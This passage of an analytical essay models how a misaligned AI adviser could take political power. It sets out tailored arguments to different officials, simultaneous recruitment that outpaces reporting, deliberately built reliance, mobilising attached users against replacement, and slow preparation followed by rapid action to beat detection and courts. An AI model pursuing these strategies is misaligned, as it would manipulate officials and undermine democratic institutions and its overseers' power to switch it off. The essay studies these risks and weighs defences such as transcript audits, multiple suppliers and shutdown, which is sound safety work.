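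A model can also argue for one proposal in different ways to different people. In a small test, AlgorithmWatch asked models which policy the evidence most strongly supported. In one case, the answer reversed when the researchers said they were writing for a politician from the center-right party instead of the center-left one, although similar changes often had no effect. A misaligned AI could tailor its arguments on purpose, presenting a data center as a source of jobs to one minister and as a national security asset to another. A human go-between does the same but has to remember what he told each person, while an AI with access to its past conversations could keep 200 versions consistent.

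The public could appear to agree too. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators, some based on letters by students and some written by GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Their Brookings article *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that legislators' reply rates to the two kinds differed by only 2%. This suggests that offices took the machine's letters for real ones, even though GPT-3 made mistakes such as introducing itself as "Rebecca Johnson", a single father. A reply does not mean that the email persuaded anyone.

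### Recruiting 200 officials

Suppose a coalition needs 200 officials and each takes three meetings to win over. A human organizer who manages five meetings a day would need 120 working days, or about five and a half months. Ten organizers could do it in 12 working days, but then ten people have to know enough of the plan to argue for it. An AI could hold all 200 first meetings on the same morning.

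The officials' time then limits how fast the AI can persuade them. If each official has one proper conversation with the AI per week, three conversations take three weeks. Officials who talk to it every day, as Wildberger does, could have all three in three days. On these assumptions, an AI needs three days to three weeks for work that takes a person almost half a year.

The weakest assumption is that three meetings are enough. If officials trust an adviser only after it has been right for six months, the AI also needs six months, though it can win over all the officials during the same period. Going slowly also helps human organizers, who can drop an argument that fails on the first few people and tell the fiftieth recruit that 49 others have agreed. An AI could gain part of this advantage by working in rounds, because after the first round of meetings it would know how all 200 officials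 had reacted.

### How likely someone is to report it

Approaching more people gives more of them the chance to raise the alarm. If each official independently has a probability *p* of reporting the approach, the chance of at least one report from *n* officials is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

| Officials approached | Chance of a report if *p* is 1% | Chance of a report if *p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
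| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

For someone organizing a conspiracy, even 1% is optimistic. The request is plainly illegal, an official who stays silent could go to prison, and one who reports it may earn the leader's gratitude. An official who hears an argument for faster data-center permits has no crime to report and usually no reason to be surprised. If he complained that the AI kept recommending data centers, his colleagues would probably see it as a policy disagreement. So 0.1% is more plausible for advice, but both figures are invented and the result depends heavily on them.

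If each official has a 1% chance of reporting the attempt, a human organizer who finishes with each one before starting on the next has an even chance of exposure by the 69th. That is about eight weeks in, with nearly two-thirds of the officials still to go. An AI that approaches all 200 at once has made its case to everyone by the time the first report comes in. But it can't stop after one bad reaction, so a clumsy argument would alarm many people on the same day, and their reports would support one another.

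The formula leaves out one advantage for the defenders, which is that chatbots can keep transcripts, unlike conversations in a corridor. An auditor who compared 200 transcripts might see a pattern that no single official could. At present, outsiders rarely get to see transcripts from the top of government. The UK released seven of a technology secretary's questions to ChatGPT, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *FOI2025-00262* (2025) records the refusal of a later request for ministers' chatbot conversations. Requests to American cities and states have produced far more. An internal auditor would not need a freedom-of-information request, but would still need a reason to check the transcripts.

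### Whether officials respond as the public does

The persuasion experiments used paid survey participants, who had little at stake. Officials may be harder to persuade because they know more about policy and hear arguments all day. But the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 experimental treatments tested on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups' responses differed significantly in only about 12% of them. This suggests that results from the public may also apply to officials.

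Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found a weakness in Kertzer's study. After they removed placebos and other unsuitable cases, 139 treatments remained, and only 28 of these had significantly moved the public. Elites and the public will look alike when both ignore a treatment. Among the 28 treatments, elites responded differently from the public in 43%. Nobody knows how closely officials resemble the participants in AI persuasion studies.

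Experiments show that information can influence real politicians. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their governments 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Facts were the weakest way to prompt action in the petition experiments, but most mayors presumably already wanted people to pay their taxes and needed only a method. An AI adviser could offer methods continually.

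The same pattern suggests that persuasion would fail when it conflicts with the other influences on a legislator: a party that can drop her, donors with interests, staff who know the subject, and voters. Sevenans (2021), in *How Public Opinion Information Changes Politicians’ Opinions and Behavior*, found that Belgian members of parliament changed their own positions when they learned that most of their voters disagreed. Real public opinion can therefore lead a politician to reject an AI's advice, though convincing fake letters could lead her to accept it. An AI would probably have the most success with technical decisions that few voters follow, such as procurement rules, and the least with an open proposal to cancel an election.

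Democracies have long survived biased advisers, including experts who exaggerate the threats in their own fields. One reason is that a human expert reaches only a few decision-makers, who also hear from experts with other biases and do most of the thinking themselves. An AI that briefs the minister, her critics and the officials who check the figures would weaken all of these protections at once.

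### Rival advisers and public resistance

The experts in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did not have an AI helping them. If AI persuades mainly by supplying more claims, a second AI could supply just as many opposing claims, and the advantage might largely cancel out. Governments are also buying different AI products. AlgorithmWatch notes that the UK Cabinet Office was moving to Google's Gemini while the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT for 2,500 civil servants. With departments using different models, a single misaligned model would reach only some of the people it needed to persuade.

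This is a good reason to keep several suppliers, but the opposing model helps only if officials consult it when they make the decision, and a busy official asks only one adviser. The opposing model would also have to be free of the same fault, and the tariff formula shows how similar different models' answers can be.

A broader objection is that power works something like an efficient market. Many people want power, so an easy new way to get it attracts competitors, and its targets learn to resist. An intruder can take over a computer almost instantly, but people in a society notice strange events and push back. On this view, an AI's first successes at persuasion would provoke defenses that stop later attempts.

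An AI could back many politicians and drop the ones who fail, but their chances of success would not be independent. If they were, backing 20 politicians with a 5% chance each would give a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. In practice, a scandal over one politician's AI adviser would make voters and journalists suspicious of the other 19, which is the kind of adaptation described in the objection. People who reply to the objection with this strategy usually add that Lenin, Napoleon and others took over countries anyway, but that repeats the mistake of counting only the famous successes.

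Some people and organizations have already begun to adapt to AI persuasion. People who hear that a chatbot is biased against their party push back more and change their minds less, although it still persuades them. AlgorithmWatch has published *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of guidelines for politicians and officials who use chatbots. In 2026 an AI agent tried to persuade a software maintainer but failed because the maintainer was vigilant.

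People begin to resist in this way when something looks wrong. In 2017, two campaigns flooded the US Federal Communications Commission with millions of automated comments on internet regulation. According to Kreps and Kriner, the campaigns were discovered because their technology was crude, since only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique. Language models can make every comment different. A minister would have even less reason to suspect advice she had asked for.

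## Keeping officials persuaded through constant contact

An AI might win over 200 officials within weeks, but it needs them to stay convinced for much longer, and the effect of a single conversation mostly wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people whom AI models, human debaters and canvassers had tried to persuade. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

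An effect on behavior faded too. In a separate experiment, talking to an AI led people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity. When they received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

If the AI only needs a minister to sign a law, one conversation is enough, because the law stays in force after the minister loses interest. But a coalition has to keep defending its laws, funding its projects and voting down inquiries, so its members must either stay convinced or have another reason to remain in it.

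### How far repeated contact could add up

If the effect shrank by the same proportion every month, it would halve about every 3.6 months. This estimate is rough because it assumes everyone answered after ten months, although some answered after about five. The remaining effect could also plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, which gives half-lives of roughly two to five months.

Now suppose an official has one such conversation a month. With a half-life of 3.6 months, 82.6% of the effect survives until the next conversation. If each conversation also adds a full 12.9 points to whatever is left of the earlier ones, the total just after a conversation climbs towards:

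*12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.826) ≈ 74 points*

That is nearly six times the effect of a single conversation, and the official would reach about five times within a year.

The effects of repeated conversations can't simply keep adding up, though. The scale has only 100 points, so someone who starts at 50 cannot move by 74, and the same formula gives almost 300 points for weekly conversations. People who already agree have less room to move, and a second conversation probably repeats some of the first one's arguments.

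A more cautious assumption is that each conversation only restores the original effect. Monthly contact would then keep it between 10.7 and 12.9 points. That may be enough for an AI, because it would keep 11 or 12 points indefinitely instead of having 2 left after ten months.

No experiment has shown which assumption is closer to the truth, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the question as future work. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help answer it. The researchers recorded conversations in which 770 Italian adults each discussed one topic with one AI model, once a week for four weeks. They told the models to point out fallacies and keep to the topic, so the data may show more about how people respond to repeated argument than about how they respond to a deliberate campaign.

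The decay may not be exponential either, since many curves fit two measurements. Most of the effect might vanish within days and leave a small remainder that lasts for years, in which case much more of it would fade between monthly conversations. However, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgment that lasted at least two weeks and even grew stronger over that time. Officials also differ from survey participants. A minister who hears the AI's position attacked every day in parliament might drop it sooner, while one who has defended it on television might hold on to it longer.

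### How advice could build its own influence

Repeated contact could also change how much an official relies on the adviser in general, whatever she thinks of a particular policy. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models this mathematically for an AI that can only give advice.

In each round, the AI sends a message. The user either does what it recommends or does what she would have done anyway. The probability that she follows the advice is ε, which measures the AI's influence over her. The influence then changes from one round to the next:

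*new ε = (1 − δ) × old ε + η × (1 − old ε)*

η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The second term shrinks as ε rises, so influence grows fastest while the user still makes most decisions herself.

An official who starts out following the advice 20% of the time, with η at 0.10 and δ at 0.02 (all invented numbers), follows it 27.6% of the time after one round, about half the time after five, and about three-quarters of the time after 16. The rate levels off at 83%. She overrules the adviser a little less often each round, without ever deciding to stop checking. Oberman compares this to someone who checks driving directions at first, but a year later may follow them turn by turn and be unable to find the way alone.

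The AI in this model is rewarded for the user's approval and does not pursue power. A user who relies on the AI approves more readily. In each round, the AI can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a more flattering and engaging one, which does. The flattering answer is slightly less useful, so it earns less approval now, but the reliance it builds can earn more approval later.

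In Oberman's numerical example, an AI that sends one flattering message at the start loses 0.1 units of approval in that round but gains an extra 0.01 in every later round. The AI values each round 5% less than the one before, so the later gains are worth 0.097 if 14 rounds follow, slightly less than the initial loss, and 0.102 if 15 follow. If each session starts from scratch, the best strategy is therefore to answer helpfully every time in sessions of 15 rounds, but to build reliance first in sessions of 16.

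A test at launch can easily miss the risk from a user's growing reliance on an AI. On the first day the user hardly follows the AI, so testers correctly find that it can do little harm, but later conversations can make the user follow it more. A short test also gives the AI no reason to build reliance. Inspecting its messages one by one may not help either, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the user already planned to do.

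Two kinds of limit work better in the model. A cap on how much of the user's behavior can follow the advice limits how much control she can lose from then on. Wiping the AI's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither undoes decisions she has already made, and Oberman notes that the people who enforce a cap may use the AI themselves.

The model is purely theoretical and heavily simplified. It treats reliance as a single number, although a minister may trust an adviser on tax but not on defense. Users can follow a message or ignore it, but they can't use it to come up with a third plan. They never lose trust in the AI after catching a mistake. The 15-round result also assumes that reliance does not fade during a session. The model is probably too optimistic about a misaligned adviser, which might value influence for its own sake and so build reliance even if this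 never won it extra approval.

### Whether people notice bad advice

Some experiments bear on these assumptions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, who argued for either the right or the wrong answer.

In the first conversation, before it had a track record, an AI adviser that disagreed with someone persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. A good record also seemed to help. AI advisers that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded people more than 90% of the time in the fifth, compared with 55% for those that had been right in two. For human advisers, the record made no clear difference.

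Bad advice reduced trust, but only if the researchers revealed the right answers. With this feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 21% of participants to abandon a correct answer they had been confident about, compared with 67% for an AI that had been right each time. Without feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded 48%. Feedback helped less when participants were unsure of their own answers. In the last conversation, they followed the always-wrong AI's advice 61% of the time, although they later rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

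Officials seldom get such clear feedback. A minister may learn whether a tax break for data centers was wise only years later, if at all. The participants also couldn't tell whether an AI's false claims were deliberate or honest mistakes, so an official who caught her AI adviser in a lie might mistake the lie for an error. But the study covered only five short chats in one session, with no reward for being right, and most of the participants were students. Months of use could have quite different effects.

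### What happens over months of use

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on long-term use of AI at work. It followed 42 hospital staff for a year as they used an AI tool to plan radiation treatment for cancer. Planning became 15% faster, and the plans became slightly better. But one planner, who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two because the AI's plan looked good enough. By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower and less skilled at planning by hand. One warned that if the tool failed for a week, things would collapse before the staff remembered how to work without it.

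Most of this evidence is self-reported by staff in one hospital system, and some resisted the trend. One made at least one plan a week without the AI to stay in practice. But other professions show a similar pattern. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) cites one study in which endoscopists lost skills after using AI in colonoscopies, and another in which novice programmers worked faster but learned less.

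People can also stop checking much sooner. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos in three rounds, and over those rounds more of them asked the AI without watching the relevant part. Even when the AI gave deceptive answers, only about 14% to 16% asked it and then checked the video.

Emotional dependence may develop more slowly. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up an experiment in which some participants talked to an AI about personal matters every day for five weeks. By the end, they felt more attached to it but did not report being more dependent on it. A year later, the researchers surveyed 114 people from the experiment about AI use they found hard to control. Those who had been more motivated to use AI tended to have more trouble controlling their use, largely because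 they turned to it to manage their feelings. How often they used it mattered less. The same pattern appeared even among people whose original motives were practical, so a minister who starts by asking for memos could end up depending on the AI for reassurance.

Flattery may also make people less inclined to consult other advisers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people took part in a three-week experiment on personal advice. Their preference for asking friends and family rather than the AI was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, with a flattering AI than with a neutral one. This small difference arose mostly because people felt understood, not because the AI had made them more certain.

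### How a human adviser compares

A human adviser can become indispensable too, but usually only to a few people. If one adviser serves 200 officials and holds five meetings a day, each official sees him every eight weeks. His persuasive effect, with a half-life of 3.6 months, fades by about 30% between meetings. He sleeps and travels, and he can't visit two wavering ministers at once on the evening before a vote. An AI could answer both within a second and remind each of the argument that worked last time. Stamina seems to matter less than availability, since the human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did not become less effective over back-to-back conversations.

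An AI would find it harder to displace an adviser who devotes himself to one minister. He may have known her for ten years, and he hears what her colleagues say over dinner. Participants in the persuasion experiments all talked to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom people already know and trust. An AI would therefore probably have the least influence over officials with an old confidant who disagrees with it.

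### Switching the adviser off

All of this contact runs through a service that someone else operates. The operator can log the conversations, replace the model or switch it off. It might replace the model without suspecting anything, because companies retire old models for commercial reasons. Unless the new model had the same aims, the misaligned AI would lose touch with every official on the same day.

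Attached users may fight such a change. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes users who mourned GPT-4o as a lost friend and called the decision cruel. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash led OpenAI to restore the model temporarily for paying users, though the company still scheduled an end to developers' access for February 2026. Ministers who objected would have more influence over a supplier than ordinary customers do. They could also argue that their staff had forgotten how to work without the AI and would struggle to keep up.

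If the service does go offline, persuasion should start to fade. Suppose 70 members of a 100-member legislature support the coalition: 40 for reasons of their own, and 30 only because the AI keeps persuading them. If those 30 leave as fast as opinions faded in the experiments, 15 will remain after 3.6 months, and the coalition will lose its majority after a little over five. With half-lives of two to five months, it would lose its majority in about three to seven months. These figures are only rough, because changing an opinion is not the same as leaving a coalition.

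Suspending the model for a four-week audit would achieve little, because more than 80% of the effect would remain. The effect would take about six months to fall to a third of its original size. Officials might also keep consulting the same model on their own phones, so removing it from government computers might not end the contact.

By then, the coalition may have given its members other reasons to stay. An official who got her job on the AI's recommendation could lose it if the coalition fell. Legislators who voted for rules the AI proposed might not want to admit a mistake. Shared guilt could be the strongest reason, because officials who have broken the law or covered something up together risk prison if they talk, whatever they now think of the AI. Some members will also have heard good arguments, which will still hold after the service ends.

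Switching the AI off therefore works best early, while the coalition's members stay mainly because they are convinced. They would then have several months to hear other advice without an AI answering every objection the same day. Even if a country had passed what Alfour calls a soft point of no return, at which people no longer want to turn the AI off, one operator willing to do it anyway could give them time to change their minds.

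## Acting faster than institutions can respond

An AI-backed coalition might lose its majority within months if someone switched the AI off, so it has a reason to lock in its power before that happens. Human leaders have mostly taken years to do this. An AI could do much of the work faster, but it could not shorten fixed waits such as a judge's term. The time it saves therefore depends on how much of the delay comes from work rather than waiting.

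### Steps an AI could shorten

| Step | What sets its pace | Can AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Staff time, and waiting to see how people react to each move | Mostly. AI can compare hundreds of plans in a day, but reactions still take days or weeks |
| Drafting laws and orders | Lawyers' time, then consultation periods, debates and votes | The drafting, yes. The rest only if the coalition changes or ignores the rules |
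| Vetting and placing people | Background checks, learning who is loyal, and waiting for vacancies | The checks, yes, and perhaps the judgment of loyalty. Vacancies, no |
| Answering critics | Staff time, and how quickly audiences change their minds | The writing, almost completely. Audiences, only partly |
| Building enforcement | Recruiting, training, equipment and buildings | Mainly the paperwork, unless machines take over the work of police and soldiers |

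Suppose a new government wants to check 4,000 candidates for public posts, and each file takes an hour. Two people would need about a year, while copies of an AI could read all the files in an afternoon. Human leaders find out who is loyal by watching people for months or years, and the AI might shorten that too. If the candidates already use it as an adviser, it may know who resents the minister and who is short of money. But it could not put anyone into a post that somebody else holds.

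Enforcement would probably speed up least, because recruits need months of training no matter who writes the training plan. But a governing coalition may not need a new force if the existing police follow its orders.

### What AI can do on long tasks

The best measurements of AI at long tasks come from METR, which tests models on tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also attempted. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant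 to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the November update, which adds much longer tasks, found some capabilities still improving exponentially. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although errors in the recorded human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

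A time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI model can complete, not how long the model takes. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can usually score the result. They leave out most of the interaction with other people that real jobs involve. Drafting a bill is fairly similar to these tasks, but deciding when to introduce it is not. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The recent acceleration that the research group Epoch AI measured likewise came mainly from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

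Judgment seems to be improving more slowly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated the newest models as borderline. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) finds a large gap between benchmarks and everyday work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

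Failure is also harder to recover from in politics. A programming agent whose code fails a test can fix it and try again, and nobody else needs to know. A coalition that tries and fails to remove a judge has warned all the other judges. If a plan needs five such moves and each has an 80% chance of working, all five succeed only about a third of the time.

However, AI could do more for a coalition than its time horizon suggests. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much government work, including the 4,000 files, consists of many short tasks like this, so an AI with a horizon of only a few hours could already do a lot of it.

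### How much time a faster AI would save

An order to reorganize the police might take 21 weeks: eight for drafting and legal checks, one for the minister to decide, and twelve for a public consultation that the law requires. An AI that did the drafting and checks ten times faster would cut the total by only a third, to about 14 weeks.

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the same point about computers in 1967, and engineers now call it Amdahl's law. If a share *f* of a job cannot go any faster and the rest runs *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

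*1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)*

A consolidation of power that would take ten years at human speed would take 3.7 years if 30% of that time were fixed and the rest ran ten times faster. The fixed part would take three years and the rest 0.7 years, making the whole process about 2.7 times faster. If only 10% were fixed, it would take 1.9 years. An AI recruiting 200 officials could be at least eight times faster than a human organizer, so ten times is not an extreme assumption.

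| Fixed share of the ten years | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 1.0 year |
| 30% | 3.7 years | 3.1 years | 3.0 years |
| 60% | 6.4 years | 6.0 years | 6.0 years |

If 30% of the time is fixed, speeding up the rest a hundredfold instead of tenfold saves less than eight months, while cutting the fixed share to 10% saves nearly two years. The fixed share therefore matters most, but nobody seems to have measured it for a real consolidation of power.

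A coalition that can change the law can also shrink the fixed share. In the police example, an emergency law that waived the consultation would cut the time the order takes from 14 weeks to less than two.

Governments differ greatly in how easily they can act before other institutions respond. *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* (Carrier and Carothers, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares the first seven months of Donald Trump's second term with seven other countries where elected leaders weakened democracy. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won 68% of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to amend the constitution, and had weakened the Constitutional Court by the end of the year. In El Salvador, Nayib Bukele's party won a supermajority in 2021 and removed every judge on the constitutional court. The new judges let Bukele get around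 term limits, and the legislature abolished them in 2025. Trump had only narrow majorities and a constitution that is very hard to amend, so he relied mostly on executive orders, emergency powers and control over federal money.

A few extra legislators could be very valuable to a misaligned AI. If it has already persuaded 60% of a parliament that can amend the constitution by a two-thirds vote, persuading another 7% might save its coalition years of waiting.

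The formula leaves out that the coalition could wait for several things at once. Suppose it needs to replace a judge, a general and the head of the election commission, and must wait a year for each to leave. A leader who handles them one after another needs three years, while one who prepares all three replacements together needs one. Human leaders often deal with one institution at a time, but an AI could track every vacancy in the country.

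### How fast the US government moved in 2025

The Trump administration moved unusually fast in 2025 without needing an AI to persuade anyone. Carrier and Carothers find that its early steps to control the federal workforce resembled measures that took about a year in Hungary. They say Trump's team began defying judges within weeks, while Poland's Law and Justice government waited months before openly rejecting the legitimacy of court rulings. When Trump issued orders against a few law firms, others gave in almost immediately, but comparable pressure in India took years to have such an effect. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey and Rafael Correa in Ecuador mostly took on institutions one at a time, whereas Trump's team acted against the bureaucracy, the courts, Congress and independent organizations at the same time.

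People disagree about what this pace means. Carrier and Carothers see a clear attempt to concentrate power in the presidency. Some scholars think the United States is no longer a liberal democracy, while others think its institutions are holding up. The president's supporters argue that the Constitution gives him control of the whole executive branch. The administration said it was rooting out waste and fraud, which fitted the message that had helped Trump win the 2024 election (Fortune, 2025).

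Even so, Carrier and Carothers judge the damage less severe than in most of the other countries, because Trump had put few of his changes into statutes or the constitution. A later president can withdraw an executive order in a day.

### The US Institute of Peace

Some fast changes are harder to undo. Congress created the US Institute of Peace as an independent nonprofit corporation to help end conflicts abroad. On March 17, 2025, after the president had dismissed most of its board, a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, forced its way into the institute's headquarters.

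The first court order came two days later. According to JURIST's *Federal court declines to block DOGE takeover of US Institute of Peace* (2025), Judge Beryl Howell called the events deeply troubling but refused to block the takeover because the institute had not shown it was likely enough to win. Before the end of the month, the staff had lost their jobs and email access.

On May 19, Howell ruled in her final judgment that the dismissals and the winding-down of the institute were unlawful (Roll Call, 2025). By then the building had closed (Michigan Public, *Federal judge blocks Trump's takeover of U.S. Institute of Peace*, 2025). On June 27, an appeals court suspended her judgment, which put the administration back in control. In December, with the case still open, the administration put Trump's name on the building (Michigan Public, *Trump is fighting the Institute of Peace in court*, 2025).

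The court could act within two days, but it needed nine weeks to decide who was right. The institute had lost its staff within two weeks.

The administration has a serious legal argument that the president may dismiss the institute's board because the institute exercises executive power. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the appeals judges thought this argument would probably win, because the institute is involved in foreign policy, which the Constitution gives to the president. Howell had concluded that the institute was outside the executive branch and that Congress could protect its board. If she was right, the administration unlawfully took apart an institution before any court stopped it, but if the administration was right, her judgment wrongly kept the president from running the institute for more than five weeks. Either way, the institute's situation changed faster than the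 courts could settle the law.

A ruling against the administration came too late to restore much of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). On March 18, 2025, a judge blocked DOGE from taking further steps to close the agency and ordered it to restore employees' email. But most of USAID's programs had already ended and only a couple of hundred staff remained, according to Michigan Public (2025). Courts sometimes act in time. The U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island barred the administration from carrying out an order to shrink several other agencies, and an appeals court refused to suspend the ban.

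### Speed and secrecy

Slow moves attract less suspicion than fast ones. When Erdoğan's party came to power in 2002, it promised EU membership and stronger rule of law, and observers abroad praised him as a democratic reformer for several years. But a slow plan gives opponents more time to discover it.

Suppose opponents have a 2% chance each month of discovering a plan that takes four years. Their chance of discovering it before it is complete is 62%. If the coalition finishes in six months instead, and rushing raises the monthly chance to 10%, their chance of discovering it falls to 47%. Rushing no longer lowers the risk of discovery once the monthly chance passes about 15%. All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much more alarming a fast plan would be.

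Opponents also need time to respond after they discover a plan. If a response takes a year, they must discover the four-year plan within its first three years, which has a 52% chance. They cannot stop the six-month plan even if they discover it on the first day. A coalition that is confident nobody can respond within six months might therefore not bother with secrecy.

It would be risky to assume that institutions will respond slowly, because alarm can make people respond faster. In December 2024, South Korea's lawmakers voted to end martial law within hours of its declaration, when it was obvious to everyone what was happening. A sudden attack on many institutions may also unite groups that usually have little to do with one another.

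The American evidence on this is mixed. Several law firms made deals with the administration instead of siding with the firms it had punished. Carrier and Carothers also think the administration acted on so many fronts that opponents found it especially hard to identify and respond to the dangerous steps. An AI that could draft a thousand orders a week could create the same confusion on a larger scale.

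A coalition could avoid much of the trade-off by preparing slowly and acting fast. Over two years it could draft laws, vet candidates and buy equipment in ways that look like ordinary government, and then take all the alarming steps in a month. This is hard for human plotters because any helper might leak the plan. An AI could do most of the preparation itself, so the public might notice only when little was left to do. A backlash might then remove the ministers who signed the orders and leave in place the AI adviser that wrote them.

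### When defenders use AI too

Journalists, opposition parties and judges can use AI too. A watchdog group could have a model read every government order on the day it appears, compare appointments across ministries and draft a lawsuit by that evening. This would help most with detection, particularly against a coalition that tries to overwhelm its opponents with the volume of its actions.

But more of the defenders' time is fixed, because both sides in a lawsuit need time to reply, judges have to hear them, and elections have set dates. Suppose a response takes 12 months at human speed and 70% of that is fixed. If AI makes the rest ten times faster, the response still takes almost nine months. Without AI on either side, the defenders could take up to nine years to notice a ten-year consolidation and have time to stop it. With AI on both sides, they have about three years to notice if 30%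 of the coalition's time is fixed, and only 14 months if 10% is.

Courts could shorten the fixed part, but much of it exists for good reason. Howell refused to block the takeover of the institute in March, then ruled against the administration in May, after both sides had argued the case more fully. A judge who let an AI decide in an afternoon would be faster, but would depend on the same kind of adviser that the ministers use.

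The people defending these institutions may be using the same model as the government. A misaligned AI that advised both the government and the opposition's lawyers could give the lawyers a slightly weaker argument, or tell a journalist that a string of appointments was routine. A trustworthy model would not mislead them, but it still could not analyze records that the government refused to release.

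Defenders might gain more from making the coalition wait than from working faster themselves. Staggered terms for judges, or consultation periods that only a large majority can waive, raise the fixed share of any consolidation. In the ten-year example, raising that share from 10% to 30% adds almost 22 months, while a tenfold speedup of the defenders' own work saves them about three months. Such rules have to exist before the coalition gains decisive influence, and they would also slow well-intentioned governments.

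## Whether elections could come in time

In most democracies, the longest fixed wait is for the next election. An AI-backed coalition that keeps to the constitution can't skip it, and opponents usually can't bring it forward, however fast their own AI works. How much the opponents can expect from waiting depends first on how often elections remove leaders who are weakening democracy.

### How such leaders lose office

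Corrales and Stokes (2026), in *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, identify 27 cases since 1999, in 22 countries, in which an elected leader eroded democracy. In 20 of them the leader left office before establishing authoritarian rule, and in 15 of those 20 the successor stopped or reversed the erosion. Only Nicaragua and Venezuela became consolidated autocracies. In the remaining five of the 27 cases, the leader was presumably still in office.

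Six leaders lost elections, in Hungary, Poland, Brazil, the United States, Botswana and Zambia. Turnout surged in all six cases, which tends to help the opposition. Another six reached their term limits, among them Vladimir Voronin in Moldova and Andrés Manuel López Obrador in Mexico. Corrales and Stokes give examples of the remaining eight exits but not a full count. The African National Congress made Jacob Zuma resign as president of South Africa in 2018, and Viktor Yanukovych abandoned the Ukrainian presidency in 2014 after weeks of protest. But protest can backfire. In Turkey in 2013, it gave Erdoğan an opportunity to repress his opponents. Impeachment has been the least effective route, largely because these leaders' parties usually control the legislature.

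This sounds much more hopeful than V-Dem's finding that democracy broke down in about 80% of declines. Much of the difference comes from definitions. V-Dem counts a breakdown once a country's elections fall below a democratic standard, while Corrales and Stokes use their worst category only for full autocracies. Hungary's democracy had broken down by V-Dem's definition, but its voters could still vote the government out.

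Stopping the erosion is also an easier test than lasting recovery, as Zambia's relapse after 2021 shows. The six defeats include Donald Trump's in 2020, and he won the next election.

The 27 leaders stayed in office for nine years on average, long enough to face two elections on a four-year cycle. Together they would have faced roughly 50 elections, and they lost six, or about one in eight. This estimate is crude, since terms differ and many of these leaders were popular early on, but it suggests that any single election is fairly unlikely to remove such a leader.

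### Hungary in April 2026

Viktor Orbán's defeat is the most surprising of the six because it came so late. His party, Fidesz, had governed Hungary for sixteen years and had won the last three elections under rules it wrote. Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), the joint work of six Hungarian monitoring groups, found that pro-government outlets made up more than 80% of the country's traditional media. Fidesz had also redrawn constituencies and abolished limits on campaign spending. In ODIHR's *Hungary's parliamentary elections* (2026), international observers likewise found that the playing field was not level, but that voters had a genuine choice and candidates could campaign freely.

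Turnout on April 12 was a record, at nearly 80%. Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 53.2% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, and Fidesz fell to 52. Orbán conceded the same night.

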